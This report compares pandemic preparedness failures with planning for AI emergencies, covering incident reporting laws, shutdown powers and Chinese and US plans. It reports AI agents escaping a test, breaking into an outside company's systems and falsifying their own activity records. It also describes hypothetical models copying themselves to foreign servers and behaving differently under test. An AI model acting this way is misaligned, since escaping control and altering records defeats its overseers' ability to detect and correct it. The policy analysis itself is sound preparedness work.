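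Other plans were poorly suited to the emergency. The British strategy discouraged most attempts to slow the virus, and the American test rules required extra review to make patients safer when the bigger danger was having no test. The crisis action plan had smaller gaps of the same kind. Its planners expected up to 20 per cent of staff to be off sick for two weeks at a time, but they did not expect that FEMA would have to empty its own headquarters.

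Robert Kadlec, who ran preparedness at HHS, blamed the influenza model. He said officials had not realised that 40 per cent or more of transmission came from people without symptoms. British influenza planners had expected some symptomless spread, so this surprise probably explains less than he suggested.

The most common problem was that plans gave agencies tasks without the power, money or supplies to do them. HHS was supposed to lead other departments but could not assign them work. Kadlec had four to six public health staff in each region, while FEMA had several hundred people. But in early February 2020, FEMA officials thought they might be able to spend only about $800 million. Washington State's team for nursing home outbreaks had three members.

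A measure can have enough resources and be carried out, yet still not be useful. By 18 May 2020 the Army Corps of Engineers had set up 37 temporary hospitals, and most stood unused. Existing hospitals did not want to divide their staff between two sites.

Authority has also become more complicated. Fefferman, DeWitte and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Insight from Centuries of Outbreak Preparedness to Improve Modern Planning Efforts*, compared modern outbreak plans with the measures in Daniel Defoe's novel about the London plague of 1665. They sorted the measures into eight types and found seven of them in Defoe, all except drugs and vaccines. But cities, states, national governments, hospitals and schools now all have plans, which may contradict one another. Planners therefore need to settle who decides, and when, at least as much as they need new measures.

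These counts should not be read as failure rates, because the twelve rows are not a random sample and six of them concern the US federal government's preparations and response, so they are not independent. Inquiries and journalists investigate failures, so a plan that works smoothly may never attract a report. South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, are famous because they did well. The judgements about what would have helped also rely on hindsight. A fairer test would select plans before an emergency and follow all of them.

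### Plans that reassure

A theory from the American sociologist Lee Clarke would explain why so many plans lacked resources. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he argued that organisations facing disasters they cannot control write "fantasy documents", mainly to persuade outsiders that someone is prepared. Planners do this by treating a rare catastrophe as a larger version of something familiar. Electricity companies, for example, based plans for nuclear accidents on plans for storms. Guillén (2001), a review of the book, also describes the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which led members of Congress to ask who would be left to write letters.

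Clarke thought of the term while studying oil spills in Alaska. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke cites the industry's plans for a 4,000-barrel spill. Planners expected 1,600 barrels to reach the shore and clean-up crews to recover 1,500 of those, or 94 per cent. Clarke writes that no response to an open-water spill had ever recovered even 20 per cent of the oil. The planners had taken their assumptions from small spills in sheltered water.

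British officials made a similar leap when they summarised their planning as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The government's 2011 press release calling the UK one of the best prepared countries also fits the theory. The strategy itself fits it poorly. Unlike the Alaskan planners, who had overpromised, the British planners promised too little. They prepared for mass deaths and doubted that anyone could stop the virus.

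The American documents fit Clarke's description even less. White House staff kept the playbook from the public, and HHS restricted a Crimson Contagion report that was full of bad news, so neither could have reassured voters. Clarke's argument applies better to what leaders said about their readiness than to what planners wrote.

Guillén suspects that fantasy documents make disasters worse by reducing vigilance, and finds Clarke undecided between that view and the view that they have no effect. The British record supports Guillén's suspicion, because the health department's assurances about its plans helped hide the danger from the centre of government in early 2020. Clarke does accept that realistic planning has reduced the harm from several disasters. One way to tell a realistic plan from a fantasy document is to check whether anyone has tried the procedure under conditions close to the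 real ones, as South Korean officials had with their emergency approvals.

### What voters reward

Politicians may also neglect preparedness because it wins them no votes. The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009). *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* combines data on federal spending and damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes with the results of five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The data cover most of the 3,141 counties in the United States. The paper compares each county with itself over time, and allows for national swings, to separate the effect of spending from lasting differences between counties.

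Voters rewarded relief spending. When it rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when a president started and finished the project within one term.

Preparedness nevertheless saved far more than it cost. According to the model, spending 1 per cent more on it over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, prevented roughly $49.4 million of damage in the next cycle:

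damage prevented per dollar = $49.4 million / $6.7 million = about $7.37

The benefits continue after that, but they shrink as flood defences wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Assuming 6 per cent depreciation and 4 per cent interest a year, Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent is worth about $15 in total.

That figure often appears without its qualifications. The published standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle alone. The figure is also an average for projects the government chose to fund, presumably including the most urgent, so the next project would probably save less. And it measures damage to property and crops, so a dollar spent on masks or laboratories could be worth much more or much less.

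From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of nearly 16 to 1. The theory predicts this imbalance, as well as the empty pandemic emergency fund and the mask stockpile that Congress never paid to refill.

The reason voters respond this way is less certain. Healy and Malhotra found that only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Money for clearing debris, which benefits everyone, had no more effect than preparedness did. In Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), the political scientist Michael Bechtel blames poor information about what preparedness achieves. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. These findings are compatible, because people can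 favour preparedness and still not know which politician paid for it.

Electoral incentives explain the missing supplies better than the failure to make decisions. Opening the playbook in January 2020, or deciding which department would lead, would have cost almost no money and lost no votes.

### Turnover, neglect and disbelief

Staff turnover better explains why the playbook went unused. The official whose office kept it and an adviser who was enthusiastic about it had both left the White House by the end of 2018. Washington State provides some evidence that continuity helps, since Lofy and the state's health secretary had worked in public health there for years and credited their long relationships with hospitals. But turnover cannot explain the inaction after Crimson Contagion. Kadlec oversaw the exercise, signed the covering message to its report and was still in his post when the virus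 arrived.

Public health specialists often describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily after an outbreak and lose interest once it fades. Sharma and colleagues attribute this cycle to tight budgets, underestimates of the risk, the difficulty of preparing for a hypothetical threat, and the temptation to let other countries pay for protection that everyone shares. They cite a model in which the chance of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 is about 20 per cent over ten years, so a minister who expects to stay in office for two years could reasonably guess that one will not happen during that time.

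The cycle fits the mask stockpile after 2009 and the shrinking of the White House pandemic office after COVID-19. It also affects what governments prepare for. Healy and Malhotra report that federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, apparently because attention had moved to terrorism after the September 11 attacks. With grants to fire departments included, most of them related to terrorism, spending rose to $3.55.

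Neglect is not inevitable, however. Taiwan kept its command centre for 16 years after SARS, and South Korea practised its approval procedure within about a year of MERS. Both had suffered serious outbreaks at home, but so had Canada, which still fared much worse in 2020.

A leader may also know what a plan requires but reject its premise. Plans for early action rest on the premise that a small outbreak could become a large one. On 26 February 2020, President Trump predicted that the country's 15 known cases would soon fall to nearly zero. Someone who believes that has no reason to order a billion masks, however good the playbook is. His administration was divided, since it had asked Congress for $2.5 billion for the response two days earlier.

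Leaders are sometimes right to disbelieve a plan. British ministers saved lives when they rejected their strategy's assumption that nobody could stop the virus. Planners could make such disagreements more productive by listing a plan's main assumptions at the front, with the evidence that would disprove each one. A leader would then have to dispute a particular assumption instead of setting aside the whole plan.

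### The swine influenza programme of 1976

In 1976 American officials acted early on little evidence, and no pandemic followed. Most explanations for unused plans nonetheless assume that officials should have acted sooner.

In February 1976, laboratories identified a new influenza virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus of 1918, and more than 200 recruits had caught it from one another. David Sencer, then director of the CDC, and Donald Millar, who ran the vaccination programme, write in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that people under 50 had no antibodies to it.

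On 13 March Sencer sent the health secretary a memo with four options and recommended the most ambitious, a vaccine for the entire population. He argued that the government could tolerate wasted money better than avoidable deaths. President Gerald Ford announced the programme later that month. They hurried because manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters they needed, as they did at the end of every season. Replacing the birds would have taken months.

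In the first trials, children did not respond to a single dose. Manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits. In January, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people harmed by vaccines, but a member of the Surgeon General's staff had returned the proposal with a note that read "This is not a problem."

Vaccination began on 1 October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks, by Sencer and Millar's count. On 16 December officials suspended it because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and is occasionally fatal. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’* reports about 450 cases. The CDC estimates one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, and the Institute of Medicine concluded in 2003 that the vaccine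 had slightly raised the risk, according to Relias Media's *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*.

A one-in-100,000 risk of a serious side effect would hardly have mattered in a severe pandemic, but no such risk was acceptable without one. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, resumed vaccination for people at high risk and dismissed Sencer. Later officials could easily conclude that they might lose their jobs for raising a false alarm.

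Califano asked two Harvard professors to find out what had gone wrong: the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, who later led the review of the WHO's response to the 2009 pandemic. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they rejected the popular view that Ford had acted for electoral reasons. They criticised experts for overconfidence in theories with little evidence, and officials for "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided".

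Sencer's memo had combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to vaccinate everyone. The government had to make the first within about two weeks because of the egg supply, but the second could have waited. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg propose making the vaccine but holding off mass vaccination until a trigger that anyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer may have worried that the White House or its budget office would block a later decision, and an automatic trigger would have addressed that too.

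*The Swine Flu Affair* also recommends that officials write down their assumptions. The 1976 vaccination programme depended on one dose being enough, on companies accepting ordinary contracts and on states being able to deliver the vaccine, but nobody had set out these conditions for President Ford. An adviser named Alexander had in effect asked Sencer, the CDC director, what evidence would make the agency change course, and what it would do instead. Without an answer, Ford had no basis for reconsidering in the summer, after months without another outbreak. Sencer and his superior had also refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic because they considered it unscientific, so "strong possibility" sounded as alarming in July as it had in March.

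Sencer and Millar make the serious objection that influenza might have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak. If infections doubled every six days, they would grow about a thousandfold in that time. The actual programme vaccinated about 4.5 million people a week, so it would have needed 44 weeks to reach all 200 million or so Americans. People would have been more eager to get vaccinated during an epidemic, but the trigger would still have had to be a very small outbreak, with vaccine and clinics ready beforehand.

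In 1976 the WHO chose to wait and see. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes that choice to limits on its member states' ability to produce vaccine, so although the choice looks wise in hindsight, it is poor evidence that the organisation had judged the danger better.

Sencer and Millar still believed that, with lives at stake, overreacting is better than underreacting. That is easier to accept for steps a government can reverse, and an injection cannot be undone. In 2020, Operation Warp Speed separated buying vaccine from giving it. Buying doses early risked wasting money but did not commit anyone to using them.

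## How an AI emergency differs from a pandemic

The pandemic record is useful to AI planners only as far as an AI emergency resembles a pandemic. Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, made an early case for the comparison in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2024). He argued that both threats can appear suddenly, while officials still know little about them, and that both involve many agencies. He thought an AI office could copy much of the White House pandemic office, including its drills, its direct access to the president and its job of clarifying which agency does what.

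*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) applies preparedness planning to three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign state steals a powerful model, or someone uses a publicly released model to develop a biological weapon. It divides preparedness into detection, escalation and response. Escalation fails if a junior official receives a credible warning but does not know whom to tell, or if a senior official does not understand why a model that is good at AI research could be a security threat.

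The comparison between pandemics and AI emergencies is strongest where the failures of 2020 had little to do with biology. HHS and FEMA could have been just as confused during a cyberattack about who was in charge, and a request to Congress for emergency money takes just as long in any emergency. The comparison is weaker where a plan depends on how a virus behaves, who can observe it and what the law allows officials to do about it.

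### Few past cases to plan from

Planners can estimate how often severe outbreaks occur by studying SARS, MERS and several influenza pandemics since 1918. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that there is no useful class of similar past events or precise model to estimate AI risk from. Forecasters' estimates of AI risk are therefore personal judgements, and often differ by orders of magnitude.

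AI emergencies are a problem for governments that decide what to prepare for by ranking risks. Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can say with confidence whether most AI emergencies fall within those limits.

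AI threats also vary more than pandemics do. Wasil pointed out that every pandemic involves a biological agent, whereas an AI emergency could be a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a system that nobody controls. A plan written in detail for one of these, as the British strategy was for influenza, would be little help with the others.

Mengesha and colleagues cite that strategy to warn against preparing for a single scenario. Their example, symptomless spread, is a poor one because the planners expected it. The warning is still sound, since the strategy left Britain without mass contact tracing.

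Their alternative is a form of capability-based planning, which works in three steps:

1. Collect very different scenarios. The team chose four types of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each type they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm. Three such features give 2³ = 8 combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one.
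2. Rate government capabilities against every scenario. A capability is an action and its target, such as containing a deployed model. Raters decide whether it is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects.
3. Choose a rule for setting priorities. A cautious government might want capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely do harm. Another might pay for those that only the worst cases require.

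A table rating each measure against different diseases would have shown that an antiviral stockpile works well against influenza but badly against most other diseases, while contact tracing is useful against many. The table might therefore have exposed the gap in British planning, but only if somebody had included a disease that officials thought they could contain.

In the team's trial, good coordination was often useful but seldom enough to stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing deployed models.

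The trial is weak evidence for any particular ranking of capabilities, because the researchers rated only 13 of the 65 themselves, each at most twice. In their judgement, a government could improvise only one of the 13 during a crisis, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them. The method also does not specify triggers, as the researchers acknowledge, so a government could build the right capabilities and still use them too late.

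### Evidence inside private companies

When an outbreak spreads abroad, patients go to hospitals that the country where it began does not control, so other countries can detect it. Thailand, for example, confirmed a case of COVID-19 while Chinese officials were still saying little in public. By contrast, if an AI model behaves dangerously inside its developer's own systems, the developer may have the only records. If the model attacks another company, that company may notice the intrusion but not know whose model is responsible.

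AI planners therefore need a reporting duty for companies equivalent to countries' duty to report outbreaks under the International Health Regulations (IHR). Companies' existing duties are narrower. A country may have to report an outbreak even if nobody has died. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires a developer to report the theft of a model or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The developer has 15 days to report a critical incident, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes, while a country has three days under the IHR.

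The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident may exclude many cyberattacks, because it includes harm to property but appears to mean only physical property. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require reports of specific events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed. These events would also make good triggers, because a developer can recognise them without judging how much the risk of a catastrophe has increased.

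A report is of limited use if officials cannot check it. SB 53 does not let California's emergency office require a technical investigation. Large developers must send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, but a developer can report less by doing less assessment. The WHO had a similar problem in January 2020, when it had to rely on what Chinese officials told it. Wasil and colleagues proposed regular interviews with companies' staff, a hotline whose operators understand AI threats, and inspectors based inside the companies, as in nuclear power plants.

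### Stopping the source

Governments could not stop the coronavirus directly, so they restricted millions of people who had done nothing wrong. A developer can switch off an AI model on its own servers, and a government with the legal power could order it to. The steps that Wasil and colleagues recommend for the first 48 hours include halting the development of a dangerous system and securing its weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. Stopping one model does much less harm than a lockdown, although the harm could still be serious if hospitals or banks depend on it.

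Early action is more attractive in an AI emergency than it was in the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. If shutting down a model turns out to have been unnecessary, the company can restart it, whereas children cannot get back months of missed school. Planners can therefore accept weaker evidence for a short shutdown than they would for closing schools.

The advantage disappears once other people have the weights, because no government can recall a model that its developer has published or a thief has copied. According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the California report behind the state's proposed shutdown power acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. COVID-19 became harder to contain gradually as it spread, whereas a single upload of an AI model can make containment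 impossible within minutes.

### Opponents that adapt

A hostile user can read a government's emergency plan, and a capable AI system might be able to as well, but a virus, though it evolves, cannot. The Institute for Law & AI notes that in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, some of them falsified records of their own activity.

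Investigators need evidence that the AI system could not have altered, such as logs on separate machines. Governments may also have to keep some details of their response secret. South Korea's openness about infections helped people avoid them, but publishing how officials track an AI system could help its user hide it. The public still needs to know who is in charge and what to do.

In the Crimson Contagion exercise, the virus followed a fixed script. A realistic AI exercise needs a team that plays the AI system or its user and reacts to each decision participants make. Exercises about deliberate biological attacks may therefore be better models than those about influenza.

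Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about deception by AI systems, which they consider an engineering problem. Defenders can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. This would be an advantage over doctors facing a new virus, but only if these tools work on the most capable models and investigators have access to them.

### Emergency powers

Before COVID-19, American health officials already had statutes for declaring emergencies, authorising tests and quarantining travellers. A national emergency declaration over AI would activate few comparable statutes, because legislators wrote most emergency laws without AI in mind. California, where several of the largest AI developers are based, has proposed a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency but does not yet have it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous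 AI models*.

Some state emergency laws may be too broad. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that many cover any "man-made" disaster that threatens life or property. A governor could use such a law in response to AI to suspend regulations or take over private property. During the pandemic, after governors had used their emergency powers, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless legislators extended them.

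The Cato Institute recommends that an emergency declaration require findings from a technical body independent of the company involved, and that it lapse unless legislators approve it within a short period, such as 14 days. The time limit is sensible and does not delay the first response. The requirement for independent findings is riskier. If the technical body has to negotiate for a company's records, it could delay the declaration, as the WHO's divided committee did in January 2020. To avoid this, the body would need staff on call and access to the records before an emergency.

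China's Emergency Response Law sets out a general framework of preparedness, early warning, response and recovery, which officials have used for disasters and disease. TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, has adopted a similar framework for AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This gives officials a familiar procedure but does not show that they could contain a dangerous model.

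### Hours instead of weeks

Governments had about three months between the first reports from Wuhan and the worst of the first wave. Shostack and Dykstra (2024) warn in *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats* that a cyber emergency may allow less time. In the first chapter's example, infections grew about 25-fold in two weeks. If the number of computers under an attacker's control doubled every six hours, the same growth would take about 28 hours.

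The six-hour figure is only an illustration, and such growth would stop when the attacker ran out of vulnerable computers. Copies of a large AI model would probably spread more slowly than ordinary malicious software, because they need powerful specialised chips. Even so, a response that depends on assembling a committee, drafting a legal opinion and asking the legislature for money could come too late for containment. Governments need to decide beforehand which official can act alone in the first hours, and require others to review that official's actions soon afterwards.

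Repair can also be faster. Software companies regularly send fixes to millions of machines, whereas the first COVID-19 vaccine took 11 months. Shostack and Dykstra cite an attack that wiped 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, which could reinstall the software. If the attackers had damaged the computers themselves, the company might have had to buy new ones, and a widespread attack of that kind could cause shortages like the mask shortages of 2020.

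### Rivalry between states

Governments already had reason to hide outbreaks, because other countries may respond with travel and trade restrictions, and they have more reasons to hide a dangerous AI capability. Reporting one reveals what the country's developers have achieved and may encourage rivals to steal the model or build their own. In the loss-of-control scenario from Wasil and colleagues, a company keeps using its system despite warnings because it fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it. Wasil and colleagues expect competition between the United States and China to put the same pressure on governments.

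Sharing can also do harm. Publishing the coronavirus genome let vaccine designers start work within days, but publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model would spread the threat. An AI agreement modelled on the exchange of pathogen samples should therefore cover incident descriptions, warning signs and ways to repair damage, but not the models. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that allies exchange scenarios, which they can write from public sources without revealing secrets.

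### A model outside its developer's control

Suppose a developer discovers that an unreleased model has copied itself to servers rented from a cloud company in another country. A pandemic-style plan would have five steps.

The developer's monitoring and the cloud company's security alerts do some of the detection work that hospitals and laboratories do in a pandemic. But there is no equivalent of the Seattle researchers, who found the virus in samples they had collected for another purpose. Unless the model attacks an outsider, the government will probably learn of the emergency only if the developer, the cloud company or a whistleblower reports it.

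Officials might find some of the assessment easier than in January 2020. Nobody had studied the new coronavirus before it infected people, but if the developer has already tested the model, officials can ask what it was able to do. They also need to know how many copies exist and which passwords the model has obtained. However, they have no widely accepted measure of severity comparable to a fatality rate, and the model may have behaved differently in tests or altered its records.

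Of the tools used in a pandemic, the emergency declaration has the weakest equivalent in an AI emergency. The US health secretary can declare a public health emergency under a law that sets out what follows. In an AI emergency, officials would first have to decide whether the incident was a crime, a cyberattack or a threat to national security, and each answer could put a different agency in charge. Meanwhile, a cloud company might voluntarily suspend the account involved for breaching its terms of service.

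Several pandemic containment measures have close equivalents in an AI emergency. Suspending the account that runs a model is like isolating a patient, and following the model's network connections is like tracing contacts. Investigators should copy the records before anyone erases the servers. But a domestic order may not bind a foreign cloud company, and there is no equivalent of closing an airport. Every company that might hold another copy of the model has to search its own systems.

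Recovery is partly routine, since affected organisations can change passwords and rebuild their machines. It is harder to know when the emergency is over. The WHO normally considers an Ebola outbreak finished after 42 days without a new case, twice the longest incubation period. A copy of a model can remain on a disk for years and still work, so no waiting period can prove that every copy is gone. Officials would have to declare the emergency over once they judged the remaining risk to be low, and keep looking for copies afterwards. Unlike in a pandemic, they would also need to decide who may approve restarting the original model.

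### The sceptical view

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that catastrophes caused by AI systems themselves deserve this much attention. They see AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, and Narayanan said in a World Bank presentation that he expects its transformative effects to take decades. They argue that organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so most dangerous behaviour will show up early. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developer did not intend, a speculative risk. By this they mean that the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the question.

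The Hugging Face incident is evidence against part of this argument, because the agents harmed an outside company during a test. Developers cannot rely on testing to catch dangerous behaviour safely if the test itself can cause damage. But no physical damage was reported, so the incident is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely.

The forecast of slow change also has limited relevance to emergencies, because an attacker does not have to wait for companies to reorganise around AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the same two researchers explain that the forecast is mainly about jobs and the economy. For misuse, they rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They want better defences in hospitals, schools and power grids, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures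 would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

They prefer resilience to limiting who can obtain powerful models. They argue that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions delay access only briefly, and that a country relying on restrictions has a single point of failure. They concede that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate. Restricting a few companies is easier, and those companies bear most of the burden. The neglected mask stockpile of 2020 suggests this is a serious weakness in their proposal, since governments may agree that resilience is better and still not fund it.

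Many lessons of 2020 hold whichever view is right. Narayanan and Kapoor support early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government and international cooperation. Wasil and his colleagues support much the same measures. Deciding who leads and rehearsing the response would also help with an ordinary cyberattack, so the work would be useful even if no AI system ever escaped control.

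The two sides disagree most about open models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing them, because this spreads defensive tools and prevents a few companies from gaining too much power, but they admit that doing so could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Wasil and his colleagues consider an irreversible release one of the main dangers.

A narrow shutdown power should be easier to agree on. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An order to stop one model that is already attacking other organisations would meet none of these conditions if it were issued under an existing law and subject to court review, whereas a ban on open models would meet the first two.

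## AI emergency plans in 2026, judged by the pandemic record

A power to shut down a dangerous model is useful only if somebody knows when to use it and whose job that is. By late 2026 China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom had all published documents that deal with AI incidents. None of these documents is a complete emergency plan for AI. Five questions, drawn from the failures of 2020, help to show what is missing:

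1. Does the plan name a lead with the power to direct other bodies? HHS led the American response on paper but could not assign work to other departments.
2. Does it name a trigger that officials can observe before they have decided to act? Two of the White House playbook's triggers were declarations that the government itself had to make.
3. Do officials already have the legal authority they would need? In Seattle, no single official could approve the testing of stored swabs.
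4. Is money available at once? The American public health emergency fund was almost empty in January 2020.
5. Has anyone exercised the plan and tracked the findings until agencies had fixed the problems? The published report on Crimson Contagion had no improvement plan.

Good answers would not guarantee a good response. The United States had the world's highest preparedness score in 2019 and still responded poorly to COVID-19. But a government with no designated lead, trigger for action or funding will have to arrange them during the emergency.

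### China's general plan and its AI guidelines

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 replaced one from 2005 and covers emergencies of every kind. The published text mentions AI security once, in a long list of things officials should monitor, along with the weather, epidemics and unusual financial movements. The plan's four categories of emergency are natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public order, none of which mentions AI. Cybersecurity and data security incidents count as accidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* says the plan places AI security incidents next to earthquakes and infectious diseases, which gives AI more prominence than the published text does.

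The lead agency therefore depends on what the AI system does. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Office would coordinate the response to a cyberattack, and the National Health Commission would handle an outbreak someone started with a model's help. In the most serious cases, the Communist Party leadership and the State Council can create a national command that includes ministries, the armed forces and local leaders. This command would have much more power over other bodies than HHS had in 2020. Before it exists, however, officials may not know which kind of emergency they face, and so which agency should lead. The plan also normally gives the first command of a major incident to the province where it happened, which is awkward if a model is running on servers in several provinces.

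The plan sets four levels of response but leaves the conditions for starting each one to specialised plans. China has had such a plan for cybersecurity incidents since 2017 and has published none for AI. Two of the general provisions would still be useful. Local officials must immediately report any event that could become a major emergency, even before it reaches the threshold, and they should raise the response level decisively for unlikely but very dangerous extreme events. These provisions partly avoid the delay of waiting for confirmed harm, but they depend on officials being willing to pass on bad news. Chinese law already prohibited late or false reports in January 2020.

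The Emergency Response Law, revised in June 2024, uses the same four categories. Officials would have to fit an AI emergency into one of them, which is probably easy for a cyberattack and harder for a model that has copied itself but has not yet harmed anyone. Under the plan, officials can requisition property and suspend business. Each level of government is expected to budget for emergencies, but the plan does not specify an amount. Agencies must also hold regular exercises and revise their plans afterwards, and officials who fail to hold the exercises can be sanctioned. American exercise doctrine has no comparable penalty. The results of any Chinese exercise for an AI emergency are not public.

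TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issued more specific guidance in September 2025. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the guidelines set four levels of severity, based on the importance of the affected service, the business loss and the harm to society. The top level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the second includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Under the guidelines, companies should form response teams, hold drills, monitor their models in real time and notify regulators of significant incidents. They can contain an incident by suspending the service or retraining the model.

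These guidelines mostly treat an AI service as a source of harmful content or as the victim of an attack. They mention AI-enabled cyberattacks only briefly and do not mention loss of control. A company whose model had escaped would find the general procedure useful but would have to work out the severity level itself. British planners made a similar choice in 2011, when they wrote in detail about the threat they knew best.

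Chinese officials have continued to build on this framework. The country's new five-year plan calls for AI safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. AI Safety in China also reported that the cybersecurity authorities responded when the AI agent OpenClaw raised security concerns in early 2026. Authorities can therefore use existing channels to warn users about an AI product, but that is much simpler than responding to an emergency.

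### The American playbook and action plan

The United States has treated AI incidents mainly as cybersecurity incidents. In January 2025 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It explains what a company should tell CISA about an attack that involves an AI system, and how CISA will share that information. Companies take part voluntarily.

CISA developed the playbook with the help of two tabletop exercises it held with companies and other agencies in June and September 2024. The exercises led to a written procedure, which is more than Crimson Contagion achieved before the pandemic. But companies that volunteer for an exercise are probably the most willing to share information, so neither exercise could show whether a company would promptly report an attack by its own model. It is not public whether anyone tracked the remaining findings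 until they were resolved.

The White House's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It recommends that the Commerce Department's standards institute work with industry to give incident response teams the standards and equipment they need for AI. It also recommends that CISA add AI to its general playbooks for cyber incidents and that agencies' security chiefs consult their AI officials. These are sensible preparations, but the plan sets no deadlines for them and gives officials no instructions to follow during an emergency.

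Neither document names a lead for an AI emergency. A 2016 presidential directive on cyber incidents put the FBI in charge of investigating and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims, which its agency CISA now does. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to protect their own systems, but it can't order AI companies to do the same. If the emergency were an outbreak, HHS would take the lead, with the weaknesses it showed in 2020. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the National Preparedness Report, the government's regular review of its readiness for disasters, did not include AI risks.

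Some money exists for the cyber part of the problem. In 2021 Congress provided $100 million over five years for a fund that the homeland security secretary can use after declaring a significant cyber incident. That is about as much as the reserve HHS drew on in early 2020. The fund would pay for technical help to a number of victims, but not for a long national emergency.

The government also has little capacity to examine the models themselves. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, has a yearly budget of $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, so the American centre has far more companies and models to cover with less money. In an emergency,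 officials would probably depend on the developer for a technical assessment of its own system.

Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills to change this have stalled in Congress, but states have partly filled the gap. California's SB 53 requires reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027. A state office that receives such a report cannot direct the FBI or CISA, so it would need to know whom to call in Washington.

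### European reporting duties and British capabilities

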